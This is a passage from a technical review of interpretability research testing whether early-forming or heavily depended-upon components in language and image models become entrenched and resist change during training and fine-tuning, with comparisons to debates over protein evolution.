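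Linked pairs of features wrote in more similar directions than unlinked pairs from the same layers. This could be because one feature influences the other, or because the autoencoders found the same signal at two points in the residual stream.

The coverage figures also lack a comparison with an equal number of other broad features, which might cover just as much of the graph. And coverage grew during training partly because the total number of active features fell. In the smaller model, coverage rose from 45 to 62 per cent between steps 80,000 and 120,000, but the number of features covered rose only from 1,396 to 1,415, while the total fell from 3,115 to 2,295. Most of that fall came from the layer 11 autoencoder, which went from 612 active features to 39.

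### The cost of removing them

Ablation gives better evidence. Stecher and colleagues removed all the persistent features from all four layers at once and measured the rise in loss. They then removed two comparison sets of about the same size, one of less persistent features from similar positions in the graph and one of features with no others nested under them, which are usually narrow.

| Features removed | Rise in loss in Pythia-160M, in nats (95% interval) | Rise in loss in Pythia-410M, in nats (95% interval) |
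|---|---|---|
| Persistent | 0.90 (0.51 to 1.26) | 0.52 (0.48 to 0.56) |
| Less persistent, similar position | 0.57 (0.27 to 0.90) | 0.14 (0.12 to 0.17) |
| Nothing nested under them | −0.01 (−0.17 to 0.12) | 0.24 (0.23 to 0.26) |

Removing the persistent features did the most damage in both models, but in the smaller model the interval for their load overlaps the one for the less persistent features. The difference could still be real because the loads come from the same texts, but showing this would require an interval for the difference itself. In the larger model the difference is clear, but features with nothing nested under them had a higher load than the less persistent features, which had many features nested under them. If nesting reflected dependence, the less persistent features should have had the higher load of the two.

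Some of the difference between the persistent and less persistent features may come from how many tokens they are active on. When Stecher and colleagues removed features one at a time and measured the damage per activation, they found no significant difference between positions in the graph. Removing a feature that is active on more tokens would then do more total damage, even if the feature is no more important on any one token. They matched the features with nothing nested under them by firing rate, but matched the less persistent ones only by layer and position.

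The strongest evidence against a general link between persistence and load comes from splitting the 51 persistent features in the smaller model into two groups. Nineteen were hard to interpret, and many of these responded to encoding errors, fragments of Chinese, Japanese or Korean characters, or the boundaries of web-page code. Removing these 19 raised the loss by 0.91 nats, almost exactly as much as removing all 51. Removing the other 32 persistent features, which responded to recognisable patterns such as word endings and discourse markers, raised it by 0.001 nats, so their combined load was about zero.

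Even the figure for the 19 is uncertain, with an interval from 0.06 to 2.55 nats. One possible reason is that the odd characters are concentrated in a few of the 32 test passages.

The loads were also measured in a network that the autoencoders had already altered, since each load is the rise in loss above that of a model running on autoencoder reconstructions. In layer 11 of the smaller model, using the reconstruction did more harm than replacing the whole layer's activations with their average. By contrast, Bayazit and colleagues report that their crosscoders usually raised the loss by less than 0.2 nats. Stecher and colleagues also describe the ablation as setting features to zero in one passage and to their average in another, and the choice can make a large difference for features that are often active.

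### Restoring the early directions

A persistent feature is active on much the same tokens at step 1,000 as at the end of training, but what it writes to the residual stream changes. Stecher and colleagues replaced the persistent features' output directions in the final network with those from step 1,000 and left everything else unchanged. The loss rose by 0.96 nats in the smaller model and 0.61 in the larger one, slightly more than when they removed the features.

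The final network therefore can't use what these features wrote at step 1,000. Either the later components changed along with the features, or they came to rely on them only afterwards. In both cases, the early output didn't become fixed, as it should have if later components had made it costly to change. (Stecher and colleagues predict that fine-tuning will also rotate the directions while preserving the activity, but have not tested this.)

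Step 1,000 may be an unusually bad choice for this test. Ge and colleagues found that most feature directions turn by nearly 90 degrees at about that step, then rotate more slowly and stay noticeably similar to their final directions. Directions from step 10,000 might do much less damage, which would suggest that the output becomes fixed later in training. The wrong direction can also damage the output in its own right, as an unnatural replacement value can in an ablation.

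Stecher and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational. To test whether later features need the persistent ones to form, researchers would have to suppress the persistent ones during training and see what fails to develop. They have done this with larger structures, as when Singh and colleagues clamped parts of the induction circuit.

### Suppressing syntactic attention in BERT

*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known experiment of this kind. It studied BERT, an early Google language model that learns to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. Some of BERT's attention heads attend to grammatically connected words, such as a noun and its adjective. This syntactic attention forms abruptly early in training, during a steep drop in the loss. Soon afterwards, the model gets much better at picking the grammatical sentence from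 each pair in a test.

To find out whether the grammatical ability needs the attention pattern, Chen and colleagues added a term to the training loss:

new loss = usual loss + λ × attention between grammatically connected words.

A positive λ suppresses syntactic attention, and a negative one promotes it. The table gives averages over three runs after 100,000 steps. Guessing would score 50 per cent on the grammar test.

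| Syntactic attention during training | Loss | Grammar accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.77 | 74% |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 74% |

Suppressing syntactic attention with a penalty throughout training prevented the sudden improvement in grammar. This is much stronger evidence of dependence than the order in which the two appeared, because the researchers changed one and the other changed with it. But the suppressed model still scored well above chance, so it must have found other ways to handle some of the grammar. Because the penalty stayed in place until the test, the lower score could mean either that grammatical ability needs syntactic attention to develop or only that the finished model uses it.

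Briefly suppressing syntactic attention did no harm. The loss was slightly lower than normal, although this advantage faded with longer training. The model therefore doesn't need syntactic attention in the first 3,000 steps to develop grammatical ability.

When Chen and colleagues suppressed syntactic attention, the model developed a different strategy, and its loss began to drop sharply at about step 6,000. They argue that the model was learning to use more distant words, regardless of grammar. It first improved at predicting hidden words in long stretches of text, then in shorter and shorter ones, and its attention depended less on how close a word was. They acknowledge that attention patterns are imperfect evidence of what a model uses.

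The effect depended on when the researchers stopped suppressing syntactic attention. If they stopped well before the alternative strategy formed, syntactic attention appeared sooner and more strongly than normal. If they stopped after it had formed, syntactic attention never had its usual sudden rise. Stopping while the alternative was forming produced the worst models.

An early structure can therefore affect what forms later even if nothing uses its output. The long-range strategy seems to have blocked syntactic attention by competing with it. In a record of training, this would look like an early structure shaping the rest of the network, but it isn't generative entrenchment, because later structures need not depend on the early one.

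Across 25 BERT models trained from different random starts, the amount of syntactic attention didn't correlate with either loss or grammatical ability, so comparing finished models would not have revealed the dependence.

### Early structures that the final network can lose

Ablating components of a finished network can also fail to show that a component was essential earlier in training. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) studied neurons in ResNet-50, an image classifier, that respond mainly to one category of image. In the early and middle layers, these neurons become common in the first few passes through the training data, and then many lose their selectivity. Ablating them in the finished network does less damage than ablating random neurons.

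Yet when the researchers penalised this selectivity from the start of training, the final network was significantly less accurate, but starting the penalty after five passes had little effect. The early selectivity helped the network learn, though Ranadive and colleagues don't know how, and the final network hardly needs it. A component's load at the end of training can therefore be low even if other components needed it in order to form.

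Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, found a similar difference in language models between removing attention heads and suppressing their formation during training. A model's word probabilities can help predict how long people take to read each word. These predictions improve early in training and then often get worse, starting at about the time syntactic and induction heads form. Removing single heads gave mixed results, but suppressing their formation reduced the decline. Aoyama and Wilcox conclude that the heads changed the course of later training rather than causing the decline directly.

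### An ability that developed anyway

A newer experiment found much less dependence on an early feature than researchers had expected. Induction heads form at about the time when language models get much better at using earlier text, which led to the idea that other forms of learning from examples develop from them. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) tested this in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* by training a one-billion-parameter model in which tokens that completed a repeated pair didn't count towards the loss, which removed 32 per cent of the training signal.

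At the end of training, the model was much worse at copying, with accuracy on repeated random sequences 66 per cent lower than the normal model's. Only one of its 128 heads ever developed a strong induction attention pattern, compared with 12 in the normal model. The smaller training signal did not cause these differences. When the researchers instead left out the same number of randomly chosen tokens, accuracy at step 5,000 was 93.5 per cent, compared with 93.7 per cent for the normal model and 13.3 per cent for the one trained without repeated pairs.

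They then tested both models on 34 tasks meant to require an answer not given in the prompt, such as continuing "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:" with "Cairo". The model trained without repeated pairs scored 19.5 per cent on average and the normal model 20.6 per cent. On some tasks, however, the answer appeared among the examples in the prompt, so a model could succeed by copying it. With those cases excluded, the model trained without repeated pairs scored 22.1 per cent and the normal model 15.1 per cent.

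This ability therefore doesn't require the sudden formation of many induction heads. It might still require a few weak ones, because the training reduced copying without eliminating it. Both models also did poorly on many of the tasks, so the result may not hold for harder forms of learning from examples.

Şahin and colleagues also looked at how the remaining induction patterns could arise. They took the output of an early layer with previous-token heads from step 5,000 of normal training and inserted it into the untrained network. The strongest induction score among the untrained later heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122. The heads that responded most were also among the strongest at the end of training. The effect is small, but it suggests that random starting weights partly determine which later heads come to use an early signal.

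### When an early component starts to matter

A component may also exist for some time before the network starts to depend on it, so knowing when it formed is not enough to date that dependence. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026) reports that Pythia-1B already had clear previous-token heads at training step 512, but that removing them did not harm its predictions.

A component that forms early can even harm performance at first. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) followed Pythia models as they learned to complete sentences with the right name. For a period early in training, the models gave a higher probability to the wrong name, the one that appears twice. At step 2,000, Pythia-160M chose the right name only 32 per cent of the time, although its loss on ordinary text was falling steadily. A set of attention heads was copying the repeated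 name. Replacing their output with an average from prompts without a repeated name improved the margin for the right name by 0.18 to 0.80 logits, depending on the model.

In the finished models, another head lowers the logit of the repeated name. At step 2,000 in Pythia-160M, this head gave less than 1 per cent of its attention to the name's second mention. Dahiya and Blondin copied the head's final weights into the early checkpoint. In the three official models they tested, this change alone produced 35 to 68 per cent of the total improvement in the margin that training eventually produced.

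The early networks must therefore already have contained much of what the suppressing head depends on. The rest of the improvement came from changes elsewhere, possibly including changes to the signals the head receives. Transplanting a late component into earlier and earlier checkpoints could show when the structures it depends on were first in place, without training a new model for each test.

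## Do heavily depended-upon components resist fine-tuning?

There is good evidence that changing an important component can damage a network's existing abilities, but little evidence that such components resist change on their own. Unlike a random mutation, gradient descent can adjust a component and the parts that depend on it together. Fine-tuning also may not penalise the damage if the new data don't involve the affected abilities.

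### Changing a part together with its dependents

Suppose a component sends out a single number *a*, and *n* later components each multiply it by a weight *b* of their own. Each product should equal 1, and the loss is

old loss = ½ × sum over the dependents of (*ab* − 1)².

At the start, *a* and every *b* equal 1. If only *a* changes, to 1.1, each product is wrong by 0.1 and the loss is 0.005*n*. The loss is 0.005 with one dependent and 0.5 with a hundred, which illustrates Wimsatt's argument. But if every *b* falls to about 0.91 at the same time, each product is still 1 and the loss is zero, however many dependents there are.

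The dependents can adapt like this only if nothing else holds them in place. Suppose each *b* also does other work, so that moving it by ε adds ½*k*ε² to the loss. When *a* moves by a small amount δ, each product is wrong by about δ + ε. The loss is lowest when ε = −δ/(1 + *k*), which leaves

cost of the change = ½ × *n* × *k*/(1 + *k*) × δ².

If *k* is zero, the change carries no penalty. If *k* is very large, the dependents can't move and the penalty is ½*n*δ², the same as for a mutation. The number of dependents therefore matters only to the extent that they are hard to change.

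### When training drops the old loss

Now add pressure from new data. Let *h* be the curvature of the old loss, which measures how sharply that loss rises as the part moves away from its trained value. In the example above, *h* is *n* × *k*/(1 + *k*). The new data would be best served by moving the part a distance *d*, and *g* is the strength of that pull:

total loss = ½*h*δ² + ½*g*(δ − *d*)².

The slope of the total is *h*δ + *g*(δ − *d*). Setting it to zero gives the shift at which training settles:

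δ = *gd*/(*g* + *h*).

With *g* = 10 and *d* = 1, a part with high curvature moves much less than one with low curvature if training keeps the old loss. If training drops the old loss, the curvature *h* disappears from the formula and both parts move the full distance.

| Curvature of the old loss | Shift if training keeps the old loss | Shift if training drops it | Damage to the old task if training drops it |
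|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.09 | 1 | 50 |
| 1 | 0.91 | 1 | 0.5 |

Fine-tuning usually falls in between, because some of the network's existing abilities are still useful on the new data. If a tenth of the old loss remains, the shifts are 0.50 and 0.99. Fine-tuning on English legal documents would therefore give some protection to a component that helps with grammar in every English text, but none to one that matters only for French.

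High curvature doesn't slow the change either once the old loss is removed. If each step closes 1 per cent of the remaining distance to *d*, the component is halfway there after 69 steps, whether the curvature *h* is 1 or 100.

Studies of fine-tuning can therefore find three things. A part may stay the same (δ is small), changing it may raise the loss a lot (½*h*δ² is large), or it may take more training steps to reach a given δ. A part is resistant only if it stays the same under real pressure to change or needs more training to change. Changing the part with a curvature of 100 in the third column of the table raises the loss a lot, but that part doesn't resist at all.

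### Circuits that survive fine-tuning

The early studies mostly found that components stayed the same after fine-tuning. Prakash, Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, studied how Llama-7B keeps track of objects. The model reads a list of which object is in which of seven boxes, then has to name the contents of one box. They found a circuit of 72 attention heads that did this as well as the whole model. They then ran the same 72 heads alone in three fine-tuned versions, replacing the output of every other head with its average. One version, Goat, was trained with LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to each matrix.

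| Model | Fine-tuning data | Accuracy of the full model | Accuracy of the original 72 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | None | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% |

Random circuits of the same size scored 1 per cent at most, so the original circuit clearly survived. When Prakash and colleagues searched the two arithmetic models again from scratch, they found circuits of 175 heads that contained roughly all of the original ones, so fine-tuning had added to the circuit without replacing it. But breaking a circuit for tracking objects would have done little to help the models with arithmetic or conversations, and accuracy at tracking objects went up. The study also didn't compare these heads with less important ones under the same training, so it can't show that they were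 unusually resistant.

A network's behaviour can also change while the ability behind it survives. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) used small models whose abilities they knew in advance. In one task, they took a model that could count one letter and fine-tuned it to count another. The two counts always differed by the same amount in the fine-tuning data, so the model could keep its old counter and add a constant. They call this kind of addition a wrapper. They could often locate the wrapper in the later half of the network, and pruning a few weights or neurons brought the old behaviour back.

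We would expect this if heavily depended-upon components were entrenched, since a change near the output disturbs few other components. We would also expect it if training makes the smallest change that lowers the loss. The fine-tuning data contained a shortcut, and a wrapper was enough to exploit it.

Fine-tuning changes circuits more when the model starts out bad at the task. In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on arithmetic, number sequences and other mathematical problems that the models usually got wrong at first. In three of the tasks, the circuit's connections changed two to three times as fast as its components, relative to the starting number of each. Part of this gap is automatic, because a component stays in a circuit as long as any one of its connections does. Still, what depends on a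 component can change during fine-tuning even if the component stays in use.

Wang and colleagues found the fewest changes in the early layers and most of the new components in the middle and later ones. This also fits entrenchment, because early layers have more of the network after them. In another model, though, fine-tuning evidently made useful changes well before the middle of the network. Perlman, Nijasure and Allan (2026), in *The Emergence of Relevance Through Axiomatic Attention Patterns During LoRA Fine-Tuning*, studied a 32-layer model that LoRA had trained to rank search results. They returned the attention weights in selected layers to their original values, which measures how much changing those layers had helped, whereas ablation measures the harm from destroying them. Undoing the changes in layers 10 to 18 did the most harm. But when they undid the changes in six neighbouring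 layers at a time, the ranking suffered more for groups within roughly the first 20 layers than for later groups.

The weights that matter most also change during fine-tuning. *Parameter Importance is Not Static* (2026) reports that the most important weights at the start overlap by less than 50 per cent with those at the end, with more turnover in the upper layers than in the lower ones. A load measured before fine-tuning may therefore be a poor guide to what the network relies on by the end.

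### Weights that only appear to resist

The same network can look resistant to fine-tuning or easily changed by it, depending on the training method. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning, where a model imitates example answers, with reinforcement learning, where it produces its own answers and is rewarded for correct ones. In Qwen3-8B-Base, supervised training on mathematics and code left 0.6 per cent of the weights unchanged, while reinforcement learning on mathematics left about 80 per cent unchanged. Across all the models they examined, the unchanged share was at most 19 per cent after supervised training and between 36 and 92 per cent after reinforcement learning.

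Rounding explains part of this. Models often store weights in the bf16 format, in which the gap between neighbouring values grows with the size of the number. Adding 0.001 to a weight just above 1 changes nothing, because the gap there is about 0.008, but the same update changes a weight near 0.01, where the gap is about 0.00006. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate so that fewer updates fell below the gap, most of the apparent stability disappeared. Supervised training can also lose updates this way. Aguilar (2026) estimates in *What Should We Freeze?* that at a learning rate of 0.0001, rounding would discard typical updates to 35.2 per cent of the MLP weights in Qwen3-1.7B.

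Reinforcement learning tended to avoid each matrix's principal weights, those that contribute most to its strongest directions, while supervised training targeted them. Rounding doesn't explain this difference. Zhu and colleagues associate the principal weights with high curvature. They argue that reinforcement learning keeps the model's outputs close to its current ones at each update, which steers changes towards directions of low curvature. This works like keeping some of the old loss in the two-term model, at least for the kinds of text used in training. Resistance therefore can't be a property of the weights alone, since the same weights look resistant only under reinforcement learning.

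Zhou, Jacobs and colleagues (2025) found in *Pay Attention to Small Weights* that large weights also tend to receive small gradients during fine-tuning, in both language and image models. They suggest that large weights hold important features from the original training and are therefore less able to change. But a small gradient shows only that slightly changing the weight would have little effect on the loss on the new data. They also found that updating only the small weights reduced forgetting, which suggests that changing large weights causes more of it. Neither result involves counting a weight's dependents, and a large weight may have very few.

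### Do the most important layers change least?

Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) made the most direct comparison between importance and change in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*. They fine-tuned all the weights of GPT-2 Small, Qwen2-0.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-2-7B on six datasets, two each for judging sentiment, answering questions and translating. They then measured how much the attention patterns had changed in each layer. To measure importance, they ran edge attribution patching on the fine-tuned models and added up the scores of the 400 strongest connections by layer.

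Disrupting the 400 highest-scoring connections reduced performance by 79 to 86 per cent, compared with 44 to 67 per cent for 400 random connections, so the scores did reflect importance. But the layers with the highest scores were generally not those that had changed most. Li and colleagues conclude that importance and change are only weakly related.

If important components resisted change, the highest-scoring layers should have changed least, and Li and colleagues don't report that pattern either. But this is a weak test of entrenchment, because a layer contains many heads, and a stable head and an unstable one can average out. The scores also describe the network after fine-tuning, which may already have moved computation to other components. Finally, they measure importance for the new task, and training pushes hardest on the components that matter for that task. They don't measure how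 many other components rely on a given one.

The last tenth of the layers changed most on a second measure, which compared each layer's activations before and after training. That would happen even if training altered every layer equally, because the residual stream in a late layer carries the changes from all earlier layers.

### Important weights that training can wreck

A language model can depend heavily on a few individual weights. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) reports that setting a handful of these weights to zero in OLMo-1B raised the model's perplexity (the exponential of its loss) 3,663-fold, which is an increase in loss of about 8.2 nats. If any weights resist fine-tuning because the model depends on them, these weights should be among them.

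They identify super weights in OLMo as the model's largest weights. They then trained only those weights and froze the rest. The test was a set of multiple-choice science questions with four options each, on which the original model scored 60.65 per cent.

| Weights trained in OLMo-1B | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 60.65% |
| 100 largest | 25.30% |
| 4,096 largest | 26.30% |
| 4,096 at random, from the same type of matrix | 64.18% |

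Training only the largest weights reduced the model's accuracy to chance, even though its loss on the training examples fell. Training the same number of randomly chosen weights improved the model. Subramanian and colleagues argue that high curvature normally suppresses updates to super weights. If so, it did not stop these weights from changing, because training could lower the loss only by changing them.

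However, most of the 4,096 weights may not have been super weights. In five other models, zeroing the weights selected by size had no measurable effect, so a weight can be large without the network depending on it heavily.

### Why fixed weights do not fix a function

Freezing a component's weights is another way to protect it, but its output can still change if fine-tuning changes its inputs. Suppose a neuron has fixed weights of 1 and −1, so it computes the difference between two earlier values. If those values are 3 and 1, its output is 2. If fine-tuning changes the first value to 1, every component that uses the neuron's output receives 0 instead of 2.

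Aguilar tested this in VGG-8, a small image classifier with no residual stream, by training a network that already recognised everyday objects and animals to recognise digits. Aguilar froze a core of the neurons that contributed most to the next layer, judged by the size of their output weights and activations. In one version, Aguilar also cut the core off from every neuron that could still change.

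With 70 per cent of the neurons frozen and the incoming paths cut, the network kept 57 per cent accuracy on the old images and reached about 81 per cent on the digits. With the paths left open, the selected core retained less than a random one did, so choosing the most important neurons helped only when nothing upstream could alter their inputs. Even isolation wasn't always enough. With 40 per cent frozen, the isolated core kept only 18.5 per cent accuracy, while freezing nothing and training at one-twentieth of the learning rate kept 32.6 per cent.

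Researchers can't easily isolate a group of neurons in a transformer, because every component reads from the shared residual stream. Aguilar measured what changed the inputs to frozen neurons in Qwen3-1.7B during fine-tuning. Attention caused about 49 per cent of the change and the trainable MLP neurons caused 27 per cent. The other 24 per cent came from the frozen neurons themselves, because the outputs they passed to one another changed when their inputs did.

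To find out whether a component has resisted change, a researcher has to compare its activity and effects on the same texts before and after fine-tuning, not just its weights. Early components also receive input from fewer other components that fine-tuning could change, so they may keep their functions regardless of how much depends on them.

### Choosing weights by curvature

Freezing can still show which weights are costly to change. Calculating the full curvature of a large model is impractical, so researchers often use the Fisher score:

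Fisher score of a weight = average over texts of (gradient of the loss with respect to that weight)².

Suppose the gradient of the loss with respect to a weight is 2 on one text and −2 on another. The average gradient is zero, so training on both texts together doesn't move the weight. But the Fisher score, which averages the squared gradients, is 4 because the loss on each text is sensitive to the weight. When a model's predictions match the data well, the score approximates the curvature *h*.

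Aguilar also devised a score called drift-value, which doesn't need gradients. Changing a weight by a small amount changes its neuron's input by that amount times the incoming signal. The score combines the usual size of that signal with how strongly the next step responds:

drift-value = (strength of the response)² × average of (incoming signal)².

If the response has a strength of 2 and the squared signal averages 0.25, the drift-value is 1. The drift-value estimates how much disturbance a change causes downstream, but only up to the end of the MLP block, so it doesn't measure reach.

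To compare the scores, Aguilar taught Qwen3-1.7B 150 invented facts. Aguilar measured retention as the model's lowest accuracy across three older multiple-choice tests. This accuracy was 0.577 before fine-tuning, and guessing would give about 0.25. In the last three rows, the additional frozen weights made up 35.2 per cent of each MLP matrix.

| Frozen during fine-tuning | Retention | Share of new facts learned |
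|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.263 | 0.988 |
| Attention | 0.356 | 0.990 |
| Attention and random MLP weights | 0.426 | 0.994 |
| Attention and MLP weights with the highest drift-values | 0.502 | 0.990 |
| Attention and MLP weights with the highest Fisher scores | 0.511 | 0.989 |

The model learned the facts equally well in every case, so differences in learning don't explain the differences in retention. Freezing weights with high Fisher scores preserved 0.085 more accuracy than freezing random weights. The difference between the two scores was too small to be reliable.

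This result also counts against resistance. If high-curvature weights stayed in place on their own, freezing them would add little protection. They must have moved enough to do harm. They may still have moved less than other weights, because a small change in a sensitive weight can do more damage than a large change elsewhere.

The set of weights with the highest Fisher scores soon changed. When Aguilar recalculated the scores on two models after 40 epochs (passes through the training data), the new set overlapped with the previous one by only 0.47 to 0.55. The overlap for drift-value was about 0.75.

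### Interference between tasks

If two tasks rely on the same components, training on one may hurt performance on the other. Li and colleagues tested 24 pairs of dissimilar tasks in each of four models, for example by fine-tuning a model on translation and then testing it on sentiment. They report that greater overlap between the two tasks' most important components was associated with a larger drop in performance on the second task.

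The results listed for individual pairs clearly support this only in Qwen2-0.5B, where the correlation between overlap and damage is about 0.55. It is about 0.26 for Llama-3.2-1B, close to zero for GPT-2 Small and about −0.28 for Llama-2-7B. In Llama-2-7B, training on one question-answering dataset reduced performance on a translation dataset by 88 per cent, although the overlap was only 3.5 per cent. Training on restaurant and business reviews reduced performance on the same question-answering dataset by less than 1 per cent, despite an overlap of 44.5 per cent.

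Li and colleagues also froze the shared components and fine-tuned the rest. In all nine combinations they tried, performance on the second task improved by 2.05 to 84.34 per cent over ordinary fine-tuning. This suggests that changes to the shared components caused some of the damage. But they don't report a comparison with freezing equally many random components, and in Aguilar's experiment, freezing random weights raised retention from 0.356 to 0.426. They also don't report how well the partly frozen models learned the first task, and models that learned less of it may have forgotten less of the second.

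Some evidence points directly against entrenchment. In *How Do Large Language Models Learn Concepts During Continual Pre-Training?*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2026) taught GPT-2 Large facts about 1,000 invented concepts, then trained it on unrelated biographies. For 500 of the concepts, they mapped the circuit that produced the facts and measured how far the logits of the right answers fell. The logits fell further for concepts with denser circuits (rank correlation 0.46) and for concepts whose circuits centred on a few highly connected components (0.45). If well-connected components resisted change, the logits for these concepts should have fallen the least.

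The same concepts had also gained more during the first stage, with nearly identical correlations (0.45 and 0.44). Yao and colleagues measured the loss in absolute terms, so if one concept gains 10 logits, another gains 2, and both then lose half their gain, the first appears to have forgotten five times as much. The relation with circuit structure may therefore partly reflect how well the model had learned each concept. Dense connections within a circuit also don't imply that many components outside it depend on it.

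Similarity between old and new material also matters. When Yao and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large on each concept together with the 100 most similar ones, the average probability of the right answers was 0.575, compared with 0.759 when they used the 100 least similar ones. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) traces this kind of interference to the vectors a model uses to look up facts. The more a new subject's vector overlaps with an old one, the more a change for the new fact also alters the old fact. The overlap before training predicted which kinds of new data would cause the most forgetting. Random identifiers, which overlap least with real names, caused a loss of at most 4 percentage points even at the largest scale.

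According to *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, a fact is also more likely to survive fine-tuning if the right answer originally led the alternatives by a wide margin. A component could therefore seem resistant because the behaviour it supports had a wide margin, even if little depends on that component.

### How much training a change takes

The parts of a network that most facts share can be the quickest to change during fine-tuning. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer on two groups of invented biographies, A and B. They then fine-tuned it on new biographies whose answers resembled those in B. The model's recall of group A collapsed before it had learned the new facts. Recall of group A then partly returned, although group A never reappeared in training. It later declined slowly.

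They explain this with a simple memory model in which each subject has a vector made up of a shared part and an individual part. The strength of the shared part is α. Early in fine-tuning, the new facts all push the model's answers towards group B, and the shared part spreads that push to every old fact:

rate of change of an old fact's internal state ≈ −α × average error signal from the new facts.

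Each new fact's own error, by contrast, affects its internal state with a weight of only 1 divided by the number of new facts. With α = 0.5 and 1,000 new facts, the common push has a weight of 0.5 and an individual correction has a weight of 0.001. Instead of resisting change, the shared direction therefore moves first and fastest, because so many facts use it. Wimsatt's organisms suffer when a shared part changes, but here the new facts all push the shared part the same way, and nothing in the training data reveals the harm to group A.

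The old facts were still stored after the collapse, since removing the shared part of the change restored recall of group A almost completely in the memory model, and subtracting the common shift eliminated the collapse in the transformer. Recall returned by itself because normalization keeps each internal state at a fixed size, so a large common shift leaves less room for the individual parts. Once telling the new facts apart requires those parts, training reverses the shift. The slow decline afterwards came from accumulated changes to individual facts.

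Researchers who test a model at only one point in training could therefore mistake a temporary loss of access for a permanent change, or mistake a recovery for resistance. Brief retraining helps distinguish lost access from permanent change. In their small models, Jain and colleagues revived an apparently lost ability with a few gradient steps on some of the original data, so the components behind it must have stayed largely intact.

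Research on unlearning, which trains a model to forget chosen examples, comes closest to measuring how hard a change is. *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning* (2026) introduces a score, calculated before unlearning begins, based on the circuit a model uses for each example. The score reliably separates easy examples from hard ones across several unlearning methods, which suggests that a network's existing structure affects how hard it is to change. But the score ranks examples, not components, and an example could be hard to unlearn because the model has several backup routes to the answer. Little would then depend on any one route, and in Wimsatt's account such redundancy makes a part less entrenched.

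## What experiment would show that dependence causes resistance?

The experiment would have to vary how many other components depend on a given component, keep everything else about it the same, and then train the network to change that component. None of the fine-tuning studies did this. Biologists have faced the same problem with proteins and spent years disagreeing over a weak correlation that other factors could explain.

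### Five measures of resistance

Drift in weights is the size of the change in a component's weights divided by their original size. It is easy to measure but not very informative, because a component's weights and its function can change separately. Similarly, *What Has Genomics Taught An Evolutionary Biologist?* reports that interactions between proteins in two yeast species changed about a thousand times more slowly than the proteins' sequences did.

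Drift in function is the change in what the component does on the same texts:

drift in function = average squared change in the component's output ÷ average squared original output.

Part of this change may come from earlier components. A researcher can exclude that part by giving the trained component the inputs it received in the original network.

The first half of Wimsatt's argument is that changing a part with many dependents does more harm. A researcher can test this by changing the function of one component at a time, by the same amount each time, while freezing the rest of the network, and measuring how much the loss on the old task rises. This rise is the old-task damage at equal drift.

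The second half of the claim is that harmful changes don't last. The most direct test is to count the training steps it takes for a component's function to drift by a chosen amount. Measuring how far the function drifts after a fixed amount of training tests the same thing less precisely. Both tests require every component to face equal pressure to change.

A researcher can also test the second half by moving the component away from its trained function, resuming the original training and recording how far the component returns. Similarly, in Wimsatt and Schank's simulations, the most valuable connections became less common early on and then spread again.

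The earlier example, in which *n* dependents each multiply a component's output *a* by a weight *b* to get 1, suggests what to expect. If a researcher moves *a* from 1 to 1.1, training can correct the products by lowering *a* or by lowering every *b*. The gradient for *a* adds up the errors of all *n* dependents, while the gradient for each *b* contains only one error. With plain gradient descent, *a* therefore moves *n* times as fast as each *b*, and for small disturbances

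share of the disturbance that *a* reverses = *n*/(*n* + 1).

*a* returns halfway, to 1.05, with one dependent and to about 1.01 with eight. But most language models are trained with optimizers such as Adam, which rescale each weight's steps by the recent size of its gradient. With such an optimizer, all the weights would move at similar speeds, and *a* would return about halfway however many dependents it had. Whether an experiment finds resistance could therefore depend on the optimizer.

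### The dispute over protein networks

In the 1960s and 1970s, several researchers predicted that proteins with more interactions would evolve more slowly. One was the chemist Richard Dickerson, and Wimsatt says that Dickerson's 1972 article on an ancient protein influenced his own thinking about entrenchment. Wimsatt also writes that some geneticists were partly aware in the 1960s that they could infer conservation from dependence, but that the idea became a major theme only in the 1990s and an essential tool after 2000.

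Genome data then made a large test possible. In 2002, Hunter Fraser, Aaron Hirsh and three colleagues reported that yeast proteins with more interaction partners had changed less since yeast and a nematode worm diverged. They thought these proteins changed less because more of each protein is directly involved in its function, not because the protein matters more to the organism. They also suggested that interacting proteins often evolve together, because a change in one creates pressure for a matching change in the other. Similarly, a network's components and their dependents could adapt to each other during fine-tuning.

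The number of interaction partners explained only about 6 per cent of the variation in proteins' evolutionary rates. In *No simple dependence between protein evolution rate and the number of protein-protein interactions*, Jordan, Wolf and Koonin (2003) compared 1,004 proteins in two yeast species and found that the number of partners explained less than 1 per cent of the variation. Only the 6.5 per cent of proteins with the most partners evolved clearly more slowly than the rest. Jordan and colleagues found no convincing relationship in bacteria.

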